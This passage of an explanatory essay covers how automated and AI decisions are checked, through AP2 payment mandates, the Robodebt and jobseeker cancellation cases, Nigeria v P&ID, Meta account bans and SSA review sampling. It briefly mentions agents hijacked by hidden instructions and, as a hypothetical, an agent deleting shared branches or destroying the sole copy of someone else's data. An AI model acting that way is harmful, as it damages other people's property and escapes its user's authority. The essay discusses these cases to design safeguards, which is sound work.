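Payment companies face the same problem when an agent shops for someone who isn't there to press "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, asks the user to sign a mandate that other companies' software can read. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the procedure:

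1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate, a list of conditions for the purchase.
2. The user reads it on a screen that no AI model controls, and signs it.
3. The agent finds a purchase and signs a "closed" mandate for that exact basket and price.
4. The seller and the payment provider compare the closed mandate with the open one, and refuse the purchase if it breaks a condition.

Ordinary code checks each purchase against the mandate's conditions, so an agent cannot argue for an exception. The protocol treats every agent as a possible attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from hijacking one. A hijacked agent might still choose a bad product, but the conditions limit how much it can spend and where.

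AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The table adds two more wishes.

| The user's wish | What a mandate can express |
|---|---|
| Two tickets to this concert | A quantity and a list of acceptable item codes |
| No more than $1,000 | A maximum amount |
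| Only from the official seller | A list of permitted sellers |
| As soon as they become available | A period in which payment may take place, but not an order to hurry |
| Close to the main stage | Only the codes of tickets that somebody has already judged close enough |
| Refundable if the concert moves | No standard condition |

A mandate can also restrict which card the agent uses, set a total budget and allow repeat purchases, such as one a month for a year. Developers can add new conditions, but they must define exactly how to evaluate each one. For example, "close to the main stage" would have to become a list of seating blocks or a distance in metres. If a seller is unsure whether it can meet the request, it can require the user to come back and confirm.

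The signature proves what the user approved, which may not be what the user wanted. AP2 leaves developers to decide how the agent works out what the user wants. An agent might take "this concert" to mean the Friday show when the user meant Saturday, and if the user signs without noticing, the wrong tickets will pass every later check. A good signing screen would therefore show the date and seat in large type and leave out the technical details.

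AP2 also differs from the fourth step in how it treats anything the mandate doesn't mention. The seller's software evaluates the conditions in the mandate, so a mandate with no list of sellers appears to permit any seller. An organisation that adopts signed mandates should require each one to include a maximum amount, a list of sellers and an expiry date. AP2 recommends the shortest practical expiry but does not require one.

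Even exact fields can be ambiguous. The documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples sets the maximum at 100.50. A program that expected cents might reject this mandate or read it as about one dollar. Before relying on machine-readable mandates, a designer should test each company's software on the same samples to see whether all the programs accept and refuse the same purchases.

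### When the mandate is a statute

A benefits agency's mandate is an Act of Parliament, so the agency cannot ask a user what the instruction meant. Two Australian cases show what happens when software does not follow the statute. Both involved conventional rule-based software, but an AI system could fail in the same way.

The Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for people who had under-reported their wages while on benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records equally among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The software would assign that person A$1,000 for every fortnight on benefits. Anyone who could not disprove the figure received a demand for repayment.

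Social security law required the agency to assess wages for each fortnight. According to Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a court later declared debts invalid if they relied solely on averaged tax data. Jenkins (2021) reported in *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds* that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people.

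The other case concerns jobseekers who repeatedly missed appointments or other compulsory tasks. Until April 2022, the law required the agency to reduce or cancel their payments if they had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" so that officials could decide against a penalty that was pointless or inappropriate, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but came in later that day. The software did not change, so when an officer recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment at once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people before the employment department paused them in July 2024, and another 45 people lost payments automatically after the pause, under a related provision.

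| Step | Robodebt | Jobseeker cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess wages for each fortnight | Consider the person's circumstances, then decide whether to cancel |
| Effect | Creates a debt from wages the person may never have earned in that fortnight | Ends the payment as soon as an officer rejects the excuse |
| Comparison | The law does not authorise the method | The law authorises cancellation, but only after a decision that nobody made |

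The jobseeker case shows that having a person in the process is not enough. Each cancellation followed a human decision, but that decision was only about the excuse. A checker who recorded the mandate as "may cancel payments" would also have missed the defect. The written mandate has to include both the power and the steps the law requires before that power can be used.

### One legal check before launch

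Reading individual files would probably not have exposed either error. A Robodebt file would contain a correct annual income, correctly divided by 26, and a letter inviting the person to respond. A cancellation file would show repeated failures and an officer's finding that there was no excuse. In each case the error was in a rule applied to every file, and a reviewer who accepted that rule would have passed them all.

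This is roughly what happened with the cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that quality checks at Services Australia, the agency that runs the payments, were unlikely to find the problem because staff assumed automatic cancellation was lawful. The employment department tested its software against its own business rules, but the Ombudsman saw no assurance that anyone had checked those rules against the statute. Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on another matter.

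Comparing the software's rules with the statute once, before launch, also takes far less work than reviewing individual files. If a reviewer spent 30 minutes on one file for each of the 433,000 people in the Robodebt case, the work would take about 135 full-time years. A lawyer with the design document needs only to find the line that divides annual income by 26 and check whether any section of the Act permits it.

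Officials did ask that question about Robodebt, and got the right answer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, reports that policy staff at the Department of Social Services advised in November 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the legislation. A departmental lawyer reached a similar but more cautious view in December. Meanwhile, staff at the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme, had drafted a proposal with a checklist recording that someone had assessed the legal risk and that no new legislation was necessary. The Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about it. The version that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

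The designers had also relied on the correction channel to make up for the method's errors, concluding that the risk of inaccurate debts was "effectively mitigated through the internal review and appeal process". But according to the earlier November advice, the government could not let such debts reach a tribunal, and the proposal might discourage people from appealing. An appeal process can't make an unlawful rule safe if most people never appeal.

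A legal check needs the power to stop a launch, and people outside the project need to see its result. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, with any legal advice attached. It also recommended making the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. Publication matters because official reassurance can be wrong. The Ombudsman cleared Robodebt in April 2017, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office during its investigation.

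Agencies have to repeat the check whenever the law or the software changes. In April 2021, Services Australia asked the employment department what removing "must" from the Act would mean, and called a meeting "critically important". The department replied that it did not intend to change its processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. The department's policy team thought the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood the amendment. A written comparison of each rule with its section of the Act would have made both assumptions less likely. Even after the outside lawyers raised the problem, the department took almost ten months to pause the cancellations.

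Checking one suspect rule does not show that the others are lawful. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) reports that a 2025 Australian court decision on a different calculation, called income apportionment, left the government with more than A$4 billion in debts to recalculate, some of them decades old. The employment department (DEWR) now plans to remove automation wherever the law requires it, according to *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

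File reviews are still needed after a clean legal check, because the check would not detect wages matched to the wrong person or a server running an old version of the software. Lawyers can also disagree. In an October 2014 note, one Human Services official read the Act as allowing averaging, though existing policy, recorded in the same note, was to assess income in the period when people earned it. When advice conflicts like this, an agency should keep the automated rule switched off until it gets an independent opinion.

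### A penalty that no rule provides for

The same check is simpler in content moderation. Suppose a platform's published rules allow it to remove a post, and to suspend an account for seven days after three removals. After the third removal, its software suspends the account and also stops recommending the user's posts for 90 days. The second penalty isn't in the published rules, so a checker can annul it even if all three posts clearly broke the rules.

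The platform can run this check on its whole system by listing every penalty the software can impose and finding the published rule for each. If a penalty has no rule, the platform should switch it off or publish a rule for future cases. It should not apply the new rule to past decisions, because a decision's mandate is the rule in force when it was made.

Many platforms would reply that their terms also allow "any other action we consider appropriate". If a checker accepts such a catch-all clause, no penalty can exceed the mandate. It is better to let the clause support a decision that a named employee makes and explains, but not a penalty that software applies automatically.

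### Vague mandates and the price of clarity

When a mandate is unclear, the doubt should usually count against whoever could most easily have prevented it. A platform writes its own rules and has lawyers to draft them, so vague wording should count against the platform. A user typing a quick instruction can't foresee every problem, but the agent can ask before it acts.

Asking has a cost as well. Let *p* be the chance that the user doesn't want the action, *h* the harm if it goes ahead, *d* the chance that the user notices the problem when asked, and *k* the cost of the interruption. A question is worth asking if

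*p* × *d* × *h* > *k*

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user did not want branches deleted from the shared server, that restoring them would take five hours, and that the user would notice the mistake half the time if asked first. Asking saves 30 minutes on average and takes perhaps one minute. For renaming a file on the user's own computer, with a 2% chance of a mistake that takes two minutes to fix, asking saves about one second.

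The value of *d* is likely to fall as the number of questions rises, because people stop reading them. Most of the actions Claude Code asked about were presumably fine, so its 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but it does mean they had little reason to expect a bad action. Because unnecessary questions make the important ones less effective, requiring explicit authority works best when it applies only to actions that could do serious harm.

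More explicit wording could defeat a statute's purpose. Parliament used "may" so that officials could respond to circumstances nobody had listed. The employment department could have replaced this discretion with a fixed rule, such as "do not cancel if the person attended later the same day". Software could apply that rule perfectly, but a person whose child was in hospital that week would get no consideration. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies not to automate discretions until they have independent legal advice.

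An agency can instead let software establish the facts and leave the decision to an officer, who records why cancellation is appropriate or not. A mandate check can then confirm that the officer had the power to decide and considered the person's circumstances. If both are true and the decision is still harsh, the claimant needs an appeal rather than a mandate check, unless the result is so bad that no mandate could justify it.

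## Listing the outcomes that may never stand

The public policy ground covers results that no institution should allow. A court applying it looks at what the award would do, and the tribunal's authority to make the award is no defence.

Courts keep this ground for extreme cases, because almost any losing party can describe its loss as an injustice. In 1824 the English judge James Burrough complained that public policy was "a very unruly horse" that might carry its rider anywhere. English courts still try to limit that danger with a definition from a 2001 shipping case. Under it, courts must use "extreme caution" and find some illegality, or a result that would be "clearly injurious to the public good" or "wholly offensive" to a reasonable and fully informed member of the public.

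Even so, two benefits officers could both read this definition carefully and disagree about whether stopping a particular payment is wholly offensive.

### Nigeria v P&ID

In January 2010, Nigeria signed a 20-page contract with Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID), a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. Nigeria was to supply natural gas for 20 years and P&ID was to build plants to process it, but neither did so. P&ID began an arbitration in 2012, and in 2017 the tribunal ordered Nigeria to pay $6.6 billion. With interest at 7%, the debt had passed $11 billion by the time the High Court in London ruled on it.

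Knowles (2023), the judge in *The Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd*, found that P&ID had obtained its arbitration award by fraud. In a witness statement to the tribunal, one of its founders claimed to explain how the contract came about but left out bribes to Grace Taiga, a Nigerian official. P&ID kept paying Taiga during the arbitration to keep the bribes secret. It also retained more than 40 of Nigeria's confidential legal documents, which let it monitor whether Nigeria had found out. The payments to Taiga that the judge relied on totalled less than $20,000.

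The arbitrators were highly experienced, but none of this was in the record before them. Nigeria first learned of the bribery in September 2019, when its financial crimes agency interviewed Taiga, and it needed the help of a New York court to uncover the earliest bribe. Nigeria found out about the legal documents in October 2021, nearly five years after the final award. The usual time limit for such a challenge is 28 days. According to Brick Court Chambers, the judge who let the case proceed called an extension of between three and five and a half years "unprecedented", but found strong initial evidence of fraud.

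After an eight-week trial, Knowles upheld Nigeria's challenge in October 2023. English courts normally send a defective award back to the tribunal. The Law Gazette reported that in December he instead set this one aside, because P&ID's behaviour had left no real prospect of justice before the tribunal, and refused permission to appeal.

The court still read the ground narrowly. Nigeria argued that bribery behind the contract was enough to defeat the award. Knowles disagreed because the parties had left disputes about the contract to the tribunal, so only fraud that affected the arbitration itself could count. He also rejected Nigeria's claims that P&ID had planned from the start to profit from an arbitration and that it had corrupted Nigeria's lawyers.

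P&ID is an imperfect model for a ground about outcomes, because Nigeria won on how P&ID obtained its award, which the English provision also covers. If P&ID had won honestly, Nigeria would probably have had to pay the $11 billion. The challenge also nearly failed. Knowles thought the result might have been different if P&ID's lawyer had drafted the witness statement a little more cautiously and the company had not kept the documents. The case shows that a narrow ground can undo an enormous error, but not that it will do so reliably.

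For AI decisions, the case is a good argument against short deadlines for the worst outcomes, since the evidence may take years to emerge. It also suggests that the organisation should look for these outcomes itself, because no benefit claimant could pay for a challenge on the scale of Nigeria's. The court ordered P&ID to pay £20 million towards Nigeria's costs as a first instalment, according to Nigeria's solicitors, Mishcon de Reya.

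### Writing the entries

An organisation can replace the general standard with a closed, published list of outcomes. It can write each entry in five steps:

1. Describe the position in which the decision leaves somebody, such as "this household has no money coming in, and nobody has spoken to it".
2. Assume that the decision-maker had full authority, and ask whether the organisation would ever defend this result in public. If it sometimes would, narrow the description until it never would.
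3. Turn the description into yes-or-no questions that a checker can answer from the record.
4. State what must happen if every answer is yes, who must do it and how soon.
5. Try the entry on a year of past decisions, and narrow it again if it flags results that most people would accept.

The second step keeps the list short. A permanent ban for child sexual exploitation is often right, so it doesn't belong on the list by itself. But if the platform cites no content, the user can't answer a terrible accusation and outsiders can't tell whether it is true.

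The table gives one example for each setting. An entry applies if the answer to all its questions is yes.

| Outcome that may never stand | Test | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| A platform permanently bans a user on an accusation of child sexual exploitation and cites no content | Is the ban permanent? Is this the accusation? Does the notice fail to identify a post, message or file? | Change the ban to a suspension and keep the data. Within three days, a trained person either identifies the content to the user or withdraws the accusation and restores the account |
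| An agency ends a household's only income without contact | Will the payment fall to zero? Does the agency have no record of other current income? Has nobody had a reply from the claimant? | Keep paying until an officer has reached the claimant by phone, in writing or in person |
| An agent destroys the sole copy of somebody else's data | Does the data belong to anyone besides the user? Has no program verified a second copy? Has the owner not agreed? | Block the deletion and ask the owner. If the data is already gone, stop writing to that storage and tell the owner at once |

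The first entry overlaps with the ground for missing reasons, but it is harder to evade because it would still apply if a platform rewrote its rules to permit unexplained bans. The platform also could not comply just by sending a better letter, because a person has to look at the content. The account stays suspended in the meantime because the accusation may be true. Sending the user the material again could be illegal, so the notice can identify it by date and location. If the police ask for secrecy, a named employee could approve a delay with a fixed end date.

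The other two entries also need precise definitions. An unanswered letter does not count as contact, and a second file with the same name counts as a copy only after a program has read it and compared the contents. The income entry needs an exception for claimants who have died, but the agency should match the death record on more than a name, or it may stop payments to a living person.

Even a narrow entry can produce a lot of work. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, writes that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. Most are presumably fake. If the total were two billion and one in 10,000 met the test, reviewers would have 200,000 cases a year. At 30 minutes each, those cases would occupy about 63 people full time.

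### The Oversight Board's first account case

The best evidence for the first entry comes from the comments on the Oversight Board's ruling of 4 June 2026, although the ban it reviewed was justified. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta's published policy lets it disable an account over a genuine risk of physical harm, even after a single violation.

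The Oversight Board upheld the ban because it considered the threats credible and found no public-interest reason to leave the two posts up. Milder penalties had also failed, as Meta had already restricted the account ten times, each time barring it from live broadcasts. The Board concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to protect the journalist. The Board's review was much closer to an appeal than to annulment.

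Most of the more than 750 public comments were about other people's bans. Many commenters said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation although they had never posted anything related to it. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts before the ban. Many said their appeals failed within moments. Some people opened a new account to buy Meta Verified, a subscription that includes live support, but got no meaningful help. Meta then disabled some of the new accounts for evading the first ban.

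These comments can't show how often Meta's bans are wrong, because commenters chose to submit them and the Board describes many of the experiences as anecdotal. But press reports describe similar problems. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban is often through more AI. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) draws on Canadian news reports about Jasmine Ault, a Toronto resident who lost a 20-year-old Facebook account in September. She could reach chatbots but no human, and Meta closed her appeal within minutes, telling her only that the account "doesn't follow our rules".

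The Board made no formal recommendations, because this was a pilot case. It instead set out principles for all platforms, several of which would help a designer:

- A platform should tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, and they should still be able to see this after a ban.
- Users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal.
- An appeal is not effective if the same automated process runs again on the same inputs. People should review borderline cases, especially where one violation leads to a ban.
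- Platforms should publish how many accounts they disable and under which rules.

The Board also criticised the lack of any penalty on Instagram between a block on live broadcasting and a permanent ban. It suggested making an account read-only for a fixed period.

The day after the ruling, LatestLY (2026) reported that Meta said it would evaluate the proposals before responding formally. Meta appears not to have responded formally by early December. It had already launched an AI support assistant, which McConnell says has made it easier to see why content was removed and to follow an appeal. Ault's experience suggests that such an assistant is of little use if it cannot get a wrong decision changed.

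Meta has since sent the Board a second account case. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), Meta banned an Instagram account in February over its profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders and a racial slur in the account name. The account had posted nothing else, and its owner did not appeal. The Board has said it expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases, so this case may lead to the first ones.

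### A closed list or an open standard

With a closed list, people know in advance which results the organisation will reverse, and a program can do much of the searching for them. But the list will miss some intolerable results, because nobody can foresee them all. Ault lost two decades of photographs and contacts, but her case would not meet the platform entry in the table, because Meta apparently never accused her of child sexual exploitation. She would have to rely on the ground that covers missing reasons.

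An open standard, such as "no decision may have an intolerable result", could cover Ault's case, but it works badly when reviewers apply it to every decision. Suppose 100 decisions in a million are intolerable. A closed list might catch 70 of them and wrongly flag 100 others. Reviewers with an open standard might catch 90, but if they also flagged 0.5% of the acceptable decisions, they would hold up about 5,000 of those, and only about one flag in 57 would be correct.

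The Oversight Board saw a similar difficulty in Meta's rules on bans. It warned that overly prescriptive rules lead to "a robotic analysis" that misses signs of harm, while too much discretion lets reviewers decide the same facts differently.

English arbitration law combines the two approaches. Section 68 of the Arbitration Act lists nine kinds of irregularity, one of which includes public policy as an open-ended ground. In P&ID, this open wording allowed Knowles to treat the secret retention of an opponent's legal advice as a reason to annul the award, which few drafters would have thought to list. A party challenging an award must also show substantial injustice, which keeps the open wording from allowing a general appeal.

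An organisation can do the same by adding a residual clause to its closed list, with strict conditions:

1. A reviewer may refer a case under the clause, but only two senior people from outside the team that runs the system may apply it, and both must agree.
2. The harm must be at least as serious as the harm in the listed entries.
3. The two may suspend the decision and order a full review, but may not replace it with one of their own.
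4. They publish their reasons, without identifying the person. Within three months, the organisation either adds a new entry or explains why it will not.

The clause applies only to cases that somebody has referred, so it avoids most of the false alarms in the example above. The organisation should count how often reviewers use it. If the clause accounts for more than about one in twenty of the decisions stopped under the list, either the list is missing a common problem or reviewers are using the clause to reopen decisions they dislike.

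### Who should write the list

An organisation that writes its own list has an incentive to leave out its most frequent or expensive failures. It can also limit what an outside body may examine. For example, the Oversight Board could not rule on a ban until Meta referred one to it.

Outsiders should decide which outcomes are intolerable, and staff who know the records should write the tests for them. For a benefits agency, the legislature or a minister could approve the list after consulting claimants' groups and an ombudsman. A platform needs an independent body that hears from both banned users and people who have received threats, because a list written for only one of these groups could easily harm the other. The developer of a software agent could set a minimum list that users may extend but not shorten, since a user has no right to give up protection for a colleague's files.

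The tests also depend on good records. In a comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, Levi Beers asks Meta to log what triggered each action, whether a model or a rule was responsible, whether a human reviewed it, and why a permanent ban was necessary. With those four items, a reviewer could answer most questions about a disputed ban.

Adding an entry should be easier than removing one. An organisation under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to delete whichever entry causes the most work, so the outside body should have to approve any deletion, and no deletion should ever affect decisions already made.

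### Harm from doing nothing

The entries so far concern things a system did, but a system can also cause severe harm by doing nothing, which leaves no decision to set aside. In the Oversight Board's case, Meta reviewed neither bullseye post promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, but Meta removed only a post that insulted her after they first intervened. It found the threats after they intervened again. The Board observed that somebody without such contacts would have had no recourse. It also thought the delay was unfair to the account's owner, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had acted on his violations sooner.

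An organisation can bring such cases within the check by treating inaction as a decision. If nobody has acted on a report by a fixed time, the system records "no action" as the outcome, and a checker can compare it with the list like any other outcome. The same rule should apply when software closes a report without showing it to a person.

| Omission that may never stand | Test | Required response |
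|---|---|---|
| A credible threat to kill or seriously injure an identifiable person stays online | Does the post name or show the person? Does it appear to threaten serious violence? Have two hours passed since a report without human review? | Stop recommending the post, have a person review it within an hour and tell the person at risk how to get help |
| A household with no income gets no answer to an urgent claim | Did the claimant report having no money? Have five working days passed without a decision? | Make an emergency payment and assign an officer |

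The first response is a review rather than automatic removal because some apparent threats are political rhetoric, and others are journalists quoting threats they received. The time limits are examples, and each organisation should set its own based on how quickly the harm could happen.

A platform's list needs to include both wrongful bans and neglected threats. If it included only wrongful bans, staff could meet their targets by banning fewer people and leaving more threats online, and if it included only neglected threats, they could meet them by banning anyone who is reported.

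## Choosing what triggers the check

Grounds and lists of intolerable outcomes help correct a bad decision only if something sends it to a checker. Four triggers can do this, and they catch different errors.

| Trigger | How a decision reaches the checker | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The person affected objects | Errors the person can recognise, including some that leave no trace in the file | Errors that people don't know about, can't recognise or have no reason to contest |
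| Automatic rule | A program tests every decision and holds any that match a description | Errors that somebody foresaw and could describe | Everything else |
| Random sample | Staff read decisions chosen by lot | Common errors of any kind | Most rare errors |
| Pattern alarm | A count, such as complaints per week, leaves its usual range | Faults that repeat across many decisions | Isolated errors, and faults that have been there since launch |

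### Complaints and Shavell's model

Relying on complaints costs an organisation little because the people affected look for the errors. The economist Steven Shavell (1995) uses this reasoning to justify appeals in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. Losing parties often have information about whether the court made a mistake. If wronged parties appeal more often than others, the higher court hears only a small set of cases in which errors are concentrated. This may be cheaper than making every trial more careful. Shavell uses the same argument to explain why disappointed litigants, rather than the higher court, start appeals.

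Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are bad, and 60% of wronged people complain but only 5% of the others do. Reviewers then receive 105 complaints, of which 60 (57%) are justified. They would need to read about 600 randomly chosen decisions to find the same number of errors.

Wronged people may complain more often simply because they are more likely to win. Let *G* be the value of a reversal to the person, *k* the cost of complaining, *w* the chance of winning if the decision was wrong and *s* the chance if it was sound. If people compare only costs and gains, the wronged complain and the others stay away when

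*sG* < *k* < *wG*

If $2,000 is at stake and wronged people have an 80% chance of winning while everyone else has a 10% chance, any appeal cost between $200 and $1,600 deters everyone except the wronged. As *A Comment on the Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* points out, people bring only legitimate appeals in Shavell's model. In real caseloads the stakes vary, so the separation is less clean. For the $112 walker in the Medicare audit, the upper limit falls to about $90, and a morning on the telephone could cost more than that. But someone with a weak case and $20,000 at stake would pay $1,000 to appeal. A costly procedure therefore deters wronged people with small claims before it deters people with weak cases and high stakes.

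Reviewers also have to judge the file and ignore the fact that somebody complained. If they reversed every contested decision without reading the file, people whose decisions were sound would soon start complaining too.

The table lists the conditions this argument needs, and what happens to each if the person gets no notice of the decision.

| Condition | Without notice |
|---|---|
| The person knows there was a decision | Fails, unless its effects make it obvious |
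| The person can judge whether it was wrong | Usually fails, because there are no reasons to compare with the facts |
| Complaining is worth the cost for a wronged person | Weaker, because the person must first find out what happened |
| The person can complain in time | Fails if the deadline passes before the person learns of the decision |
| The error harms the person who could complain | Unaffected |
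| The reviewer reverses bad decisions more often than sound ones | Unaffected |

An organisation can easily overlook these failures. If only 30% of people in the earlier example receive a notice, reviewers get about 18 justified complaints and 14 unjustified ones. The share of justified complaints is still about 57%, so the reversal rate barely changes, but errors left in place rise from 40 to 82. The true figure could be higher, because the fault that causes a wrong decision can also stop the notice from arriving. For example, software that matches a claimant to the wrong record may also take the address from that record.

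One remedy is to make the organisation bear the consequences of a missing notice. When the US Social Security Administration (SSA) denies a disability claim on non-medical grounds, an employee must prepare a notice that states the decision, its justification and the claimant's appeal rights. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025), the application stays open if the notice lacks this information. An agency that uses AI could apply the same rule to any adverse decision and start the appeal period only once its records show a complete notice. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, also recommends giving reasons early enough and in enough detail for people to contest a decision.

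Appeals may also prevent errors. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that adjudicators who can anticipate an appeal will decide better to avoid one, so the threat can improve decisions even when few people appeal. Software does not respond to this threat, but its developers and managers might, though only if reversals have consequences for them. They might also take less care if they expect appeals to catch their mistakes, as the designers of Robodebt did.

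### Reviews that nobody asked for

In an own-motion review, the institution starts the review without a complaint. SSA does this on a large scale, mostly for decisions in the claimant's favour. Shavell's argument supports this practice, because someone who wrongly receives a benefit will not appeal and there is no opposing party to appeal instead.

State agencies make the first decision on most disability claims. Federal law requires the Social Security Administration (SSA) to review at least half of their approvals before paying. According to SSA's manual page *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2025), SSA uses a predictive model to identify the approvals most likely to be wrong, then reviews a random sample of those. The table gives the results for fiscal year 2024 from SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*.

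| Stage | Number | Share of reviewed approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals by state agencies | 691,173 | – |
| Reviewed before payment | 354,496 | 100% |
| Returned to the state agency for correction | 14,616 | 4.1% |
| Expected to become denials | 5,707 | 1.6% |
| Expected to remain denials after appeals | 3,143 | 0.9% |

Even with a model to guide them, reviewers read about 62 files for each decision that changed, while Medicare Advantage insurers changed one decision for every 1.2 appeals. The programmes are very different, but Shavell's argument predicts a gap in this direction.

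SSA still finds the reviews worthwhile. It estimates that they cost $74 million, including later appeals, and save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, or about $12 for every dollar spent. This calculation leaves out any harm to claimants whose sound approvals were delayed by a review. SSA also expects appeals to undo about 45% of the changes. Some of those claimants may win with new evidence, but the figure suggests that own-motion reviewers also make a fair number of mistakes. Anyone who loses a benefit through such a review needs notice and a chance to appeal as much as someone whose claim is denied at the start.

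The law sets no such quota for denials. SSA can choose to run a targeted denial review, which uses a similar model to select denials likely to contain errors. State agencies must correct any errors the review finds, but these do not count against their accuracy scores. The imbalance is partly reasonable, since people can appeal a denial. But correcting a wrong denial costs the government money, so a test based on budget savings would never favour looking for wrong denials.

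#### Unappealed hearing decisions

A claimant who loses twice at the first stages can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. SSA's Appeals Council may review the judge's decision on its own motion within 60 days. Under the regulation *Appeals Council initiates review*, it finds cases in three ways:

- Random sampling.
- Selective sampling, which looks for issues or fact patterns that make an error more likely.
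- Referrals from the staff who put decisions into effect. They may refer a decision that has a clerical error affecting the outcome, clearly conflicts with the law or is unclear on a point that matters.

The reasons for referral closely resemble the slip rule, manifest excess of powers and failure to state reasons, although SSA's process is unrelated to arbitration. The staff are unlikely to see a wrong denial, because they handle decisions that need action, such as a payment, and a denial usually needs none.

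The Council must tell the claimant about the review and enclose a copy of any written referral. If no final decision is made within 110 days of the judge's ruling, SSA pays interim benefits where appropriate, and the claimant keeps them unless they were obtained by fraud. According to the manual page *Own Motion Review* (2016), the Council generally excludes urgent cases, such as terminal illness, and ignores errors that would not change the outcome.

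The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable Hearing Decisions* (2017) reports that SSA reviewed 26,177 randomly chosen favourable decisions, or 1.4% of the total, between fiscal years 2011 and 2015. About four in five went straight to payment. Of the cases from 2011, about 5% ended in a denial or dismissal. Claimants whose 2014 cases went back to a judge waited an average of 483 days.

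At first, the Council looked only at approvals. ACUS noted that the Council had reviewed 7,074 of them in fiscal year 2012, but had not yet reviewed any unappealed denials and had declined in recent years to use selective sampling. By 2014 the Council was selecting about 1,000 cases a year by risk, and its manual now covers unfavourable decisions too. It is hard to tell how often the Council reviews them, because SSA's dataset *AC Own Motion Percentage of Randomly Sampled Cases* (2020) covers only favourable decisions, and its catalogue entry has no file to download.

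ACUS (2026) also recommended quality assurance for the stage after an award, when an agency works out the amount and pays it. The 2017 audit found that SSA had failed to stop payments in nine of 190 cases from 2011 in which a review had led to a denial or dismissal. One claimant received more than $90,200 as a result. A trigger based only on the decision would miss these payment errors, because the decision itself was correct by then.

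### How many files to read

A random sample is the only one of the four triggers that can measure how many errors exist. If a share *e* of decisions is bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions include no bad one is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *e* ≈ 3/*n*

If reviewers read 300 files and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which is 3 divided by 300. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A system that makes a million decisions a year could still make nearly 10,000 bad ones. A single error in the 300 files would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

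The size of the caseload hardly affects how precisely a sample measures the error rate, provided the sample is a small part of the caseload. The Medicare audit drew 250 denials from about 12,000, while SSA's inspector general drew 250 cases from about 2.5 million people denied disability insurance. If neither sample had contained any errors, the upper limit on the error rate would have been about 1.2% in both.

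The same formula gives the number of files reviewers must read to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The last column assumes 30 minutes per file.

| Error occurs once in | Files needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 decisions | 29 | 15 hours |
| 100 decisions | 299 | 150 hours |
| 1,000 decisions | 2,995 | 1,500 hours |
| 10,000 decisions | 29,956 | 15,000 hours |

The last row would require more than nine reviewers working for a year, who would probably see only a few examples of the error. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare errors, however serious.

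These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they miss 40% of the errors in the sample, the limit after a clean sample rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*, and the last row of the table becomes about 50,000 files. Seeded test cases, which are decisions known to be bad, can be used to measure how often reviewers miss errors. If reviewers share a mistaken belief about the law, as staff did in the Australian jobseeker cases, a clean sample is very little evidence that the decisions were correct.

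### Sampling risky groups more heavily

Reviewers find more errors if they concentrate on the decisions most likely to contain them, but they then have to adjust their estimate of the overall error rate. For example, an agency might stop 10,000 payments in a month, including 1,000 where the name or date of birth in the wage record differs from the one in the claimant's file. It might then read 200 files from those 1,000 cases and 200 from the other 9,000.

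| Group | Decisions | Files read | Errors found | Decisions each file represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details disagree | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Details agree | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 45 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 34 | – | 330 |

Dividing 34 errors by 400 files gives an error rate of 8.5%, which is far too high because half the files came from the risky group. Weighting each file by the number of decisions it represents gives 330 errors, or 3.3%. More than half of those errors are in the group that looked safe, so an agency that read only risky files would miss most of its errors.

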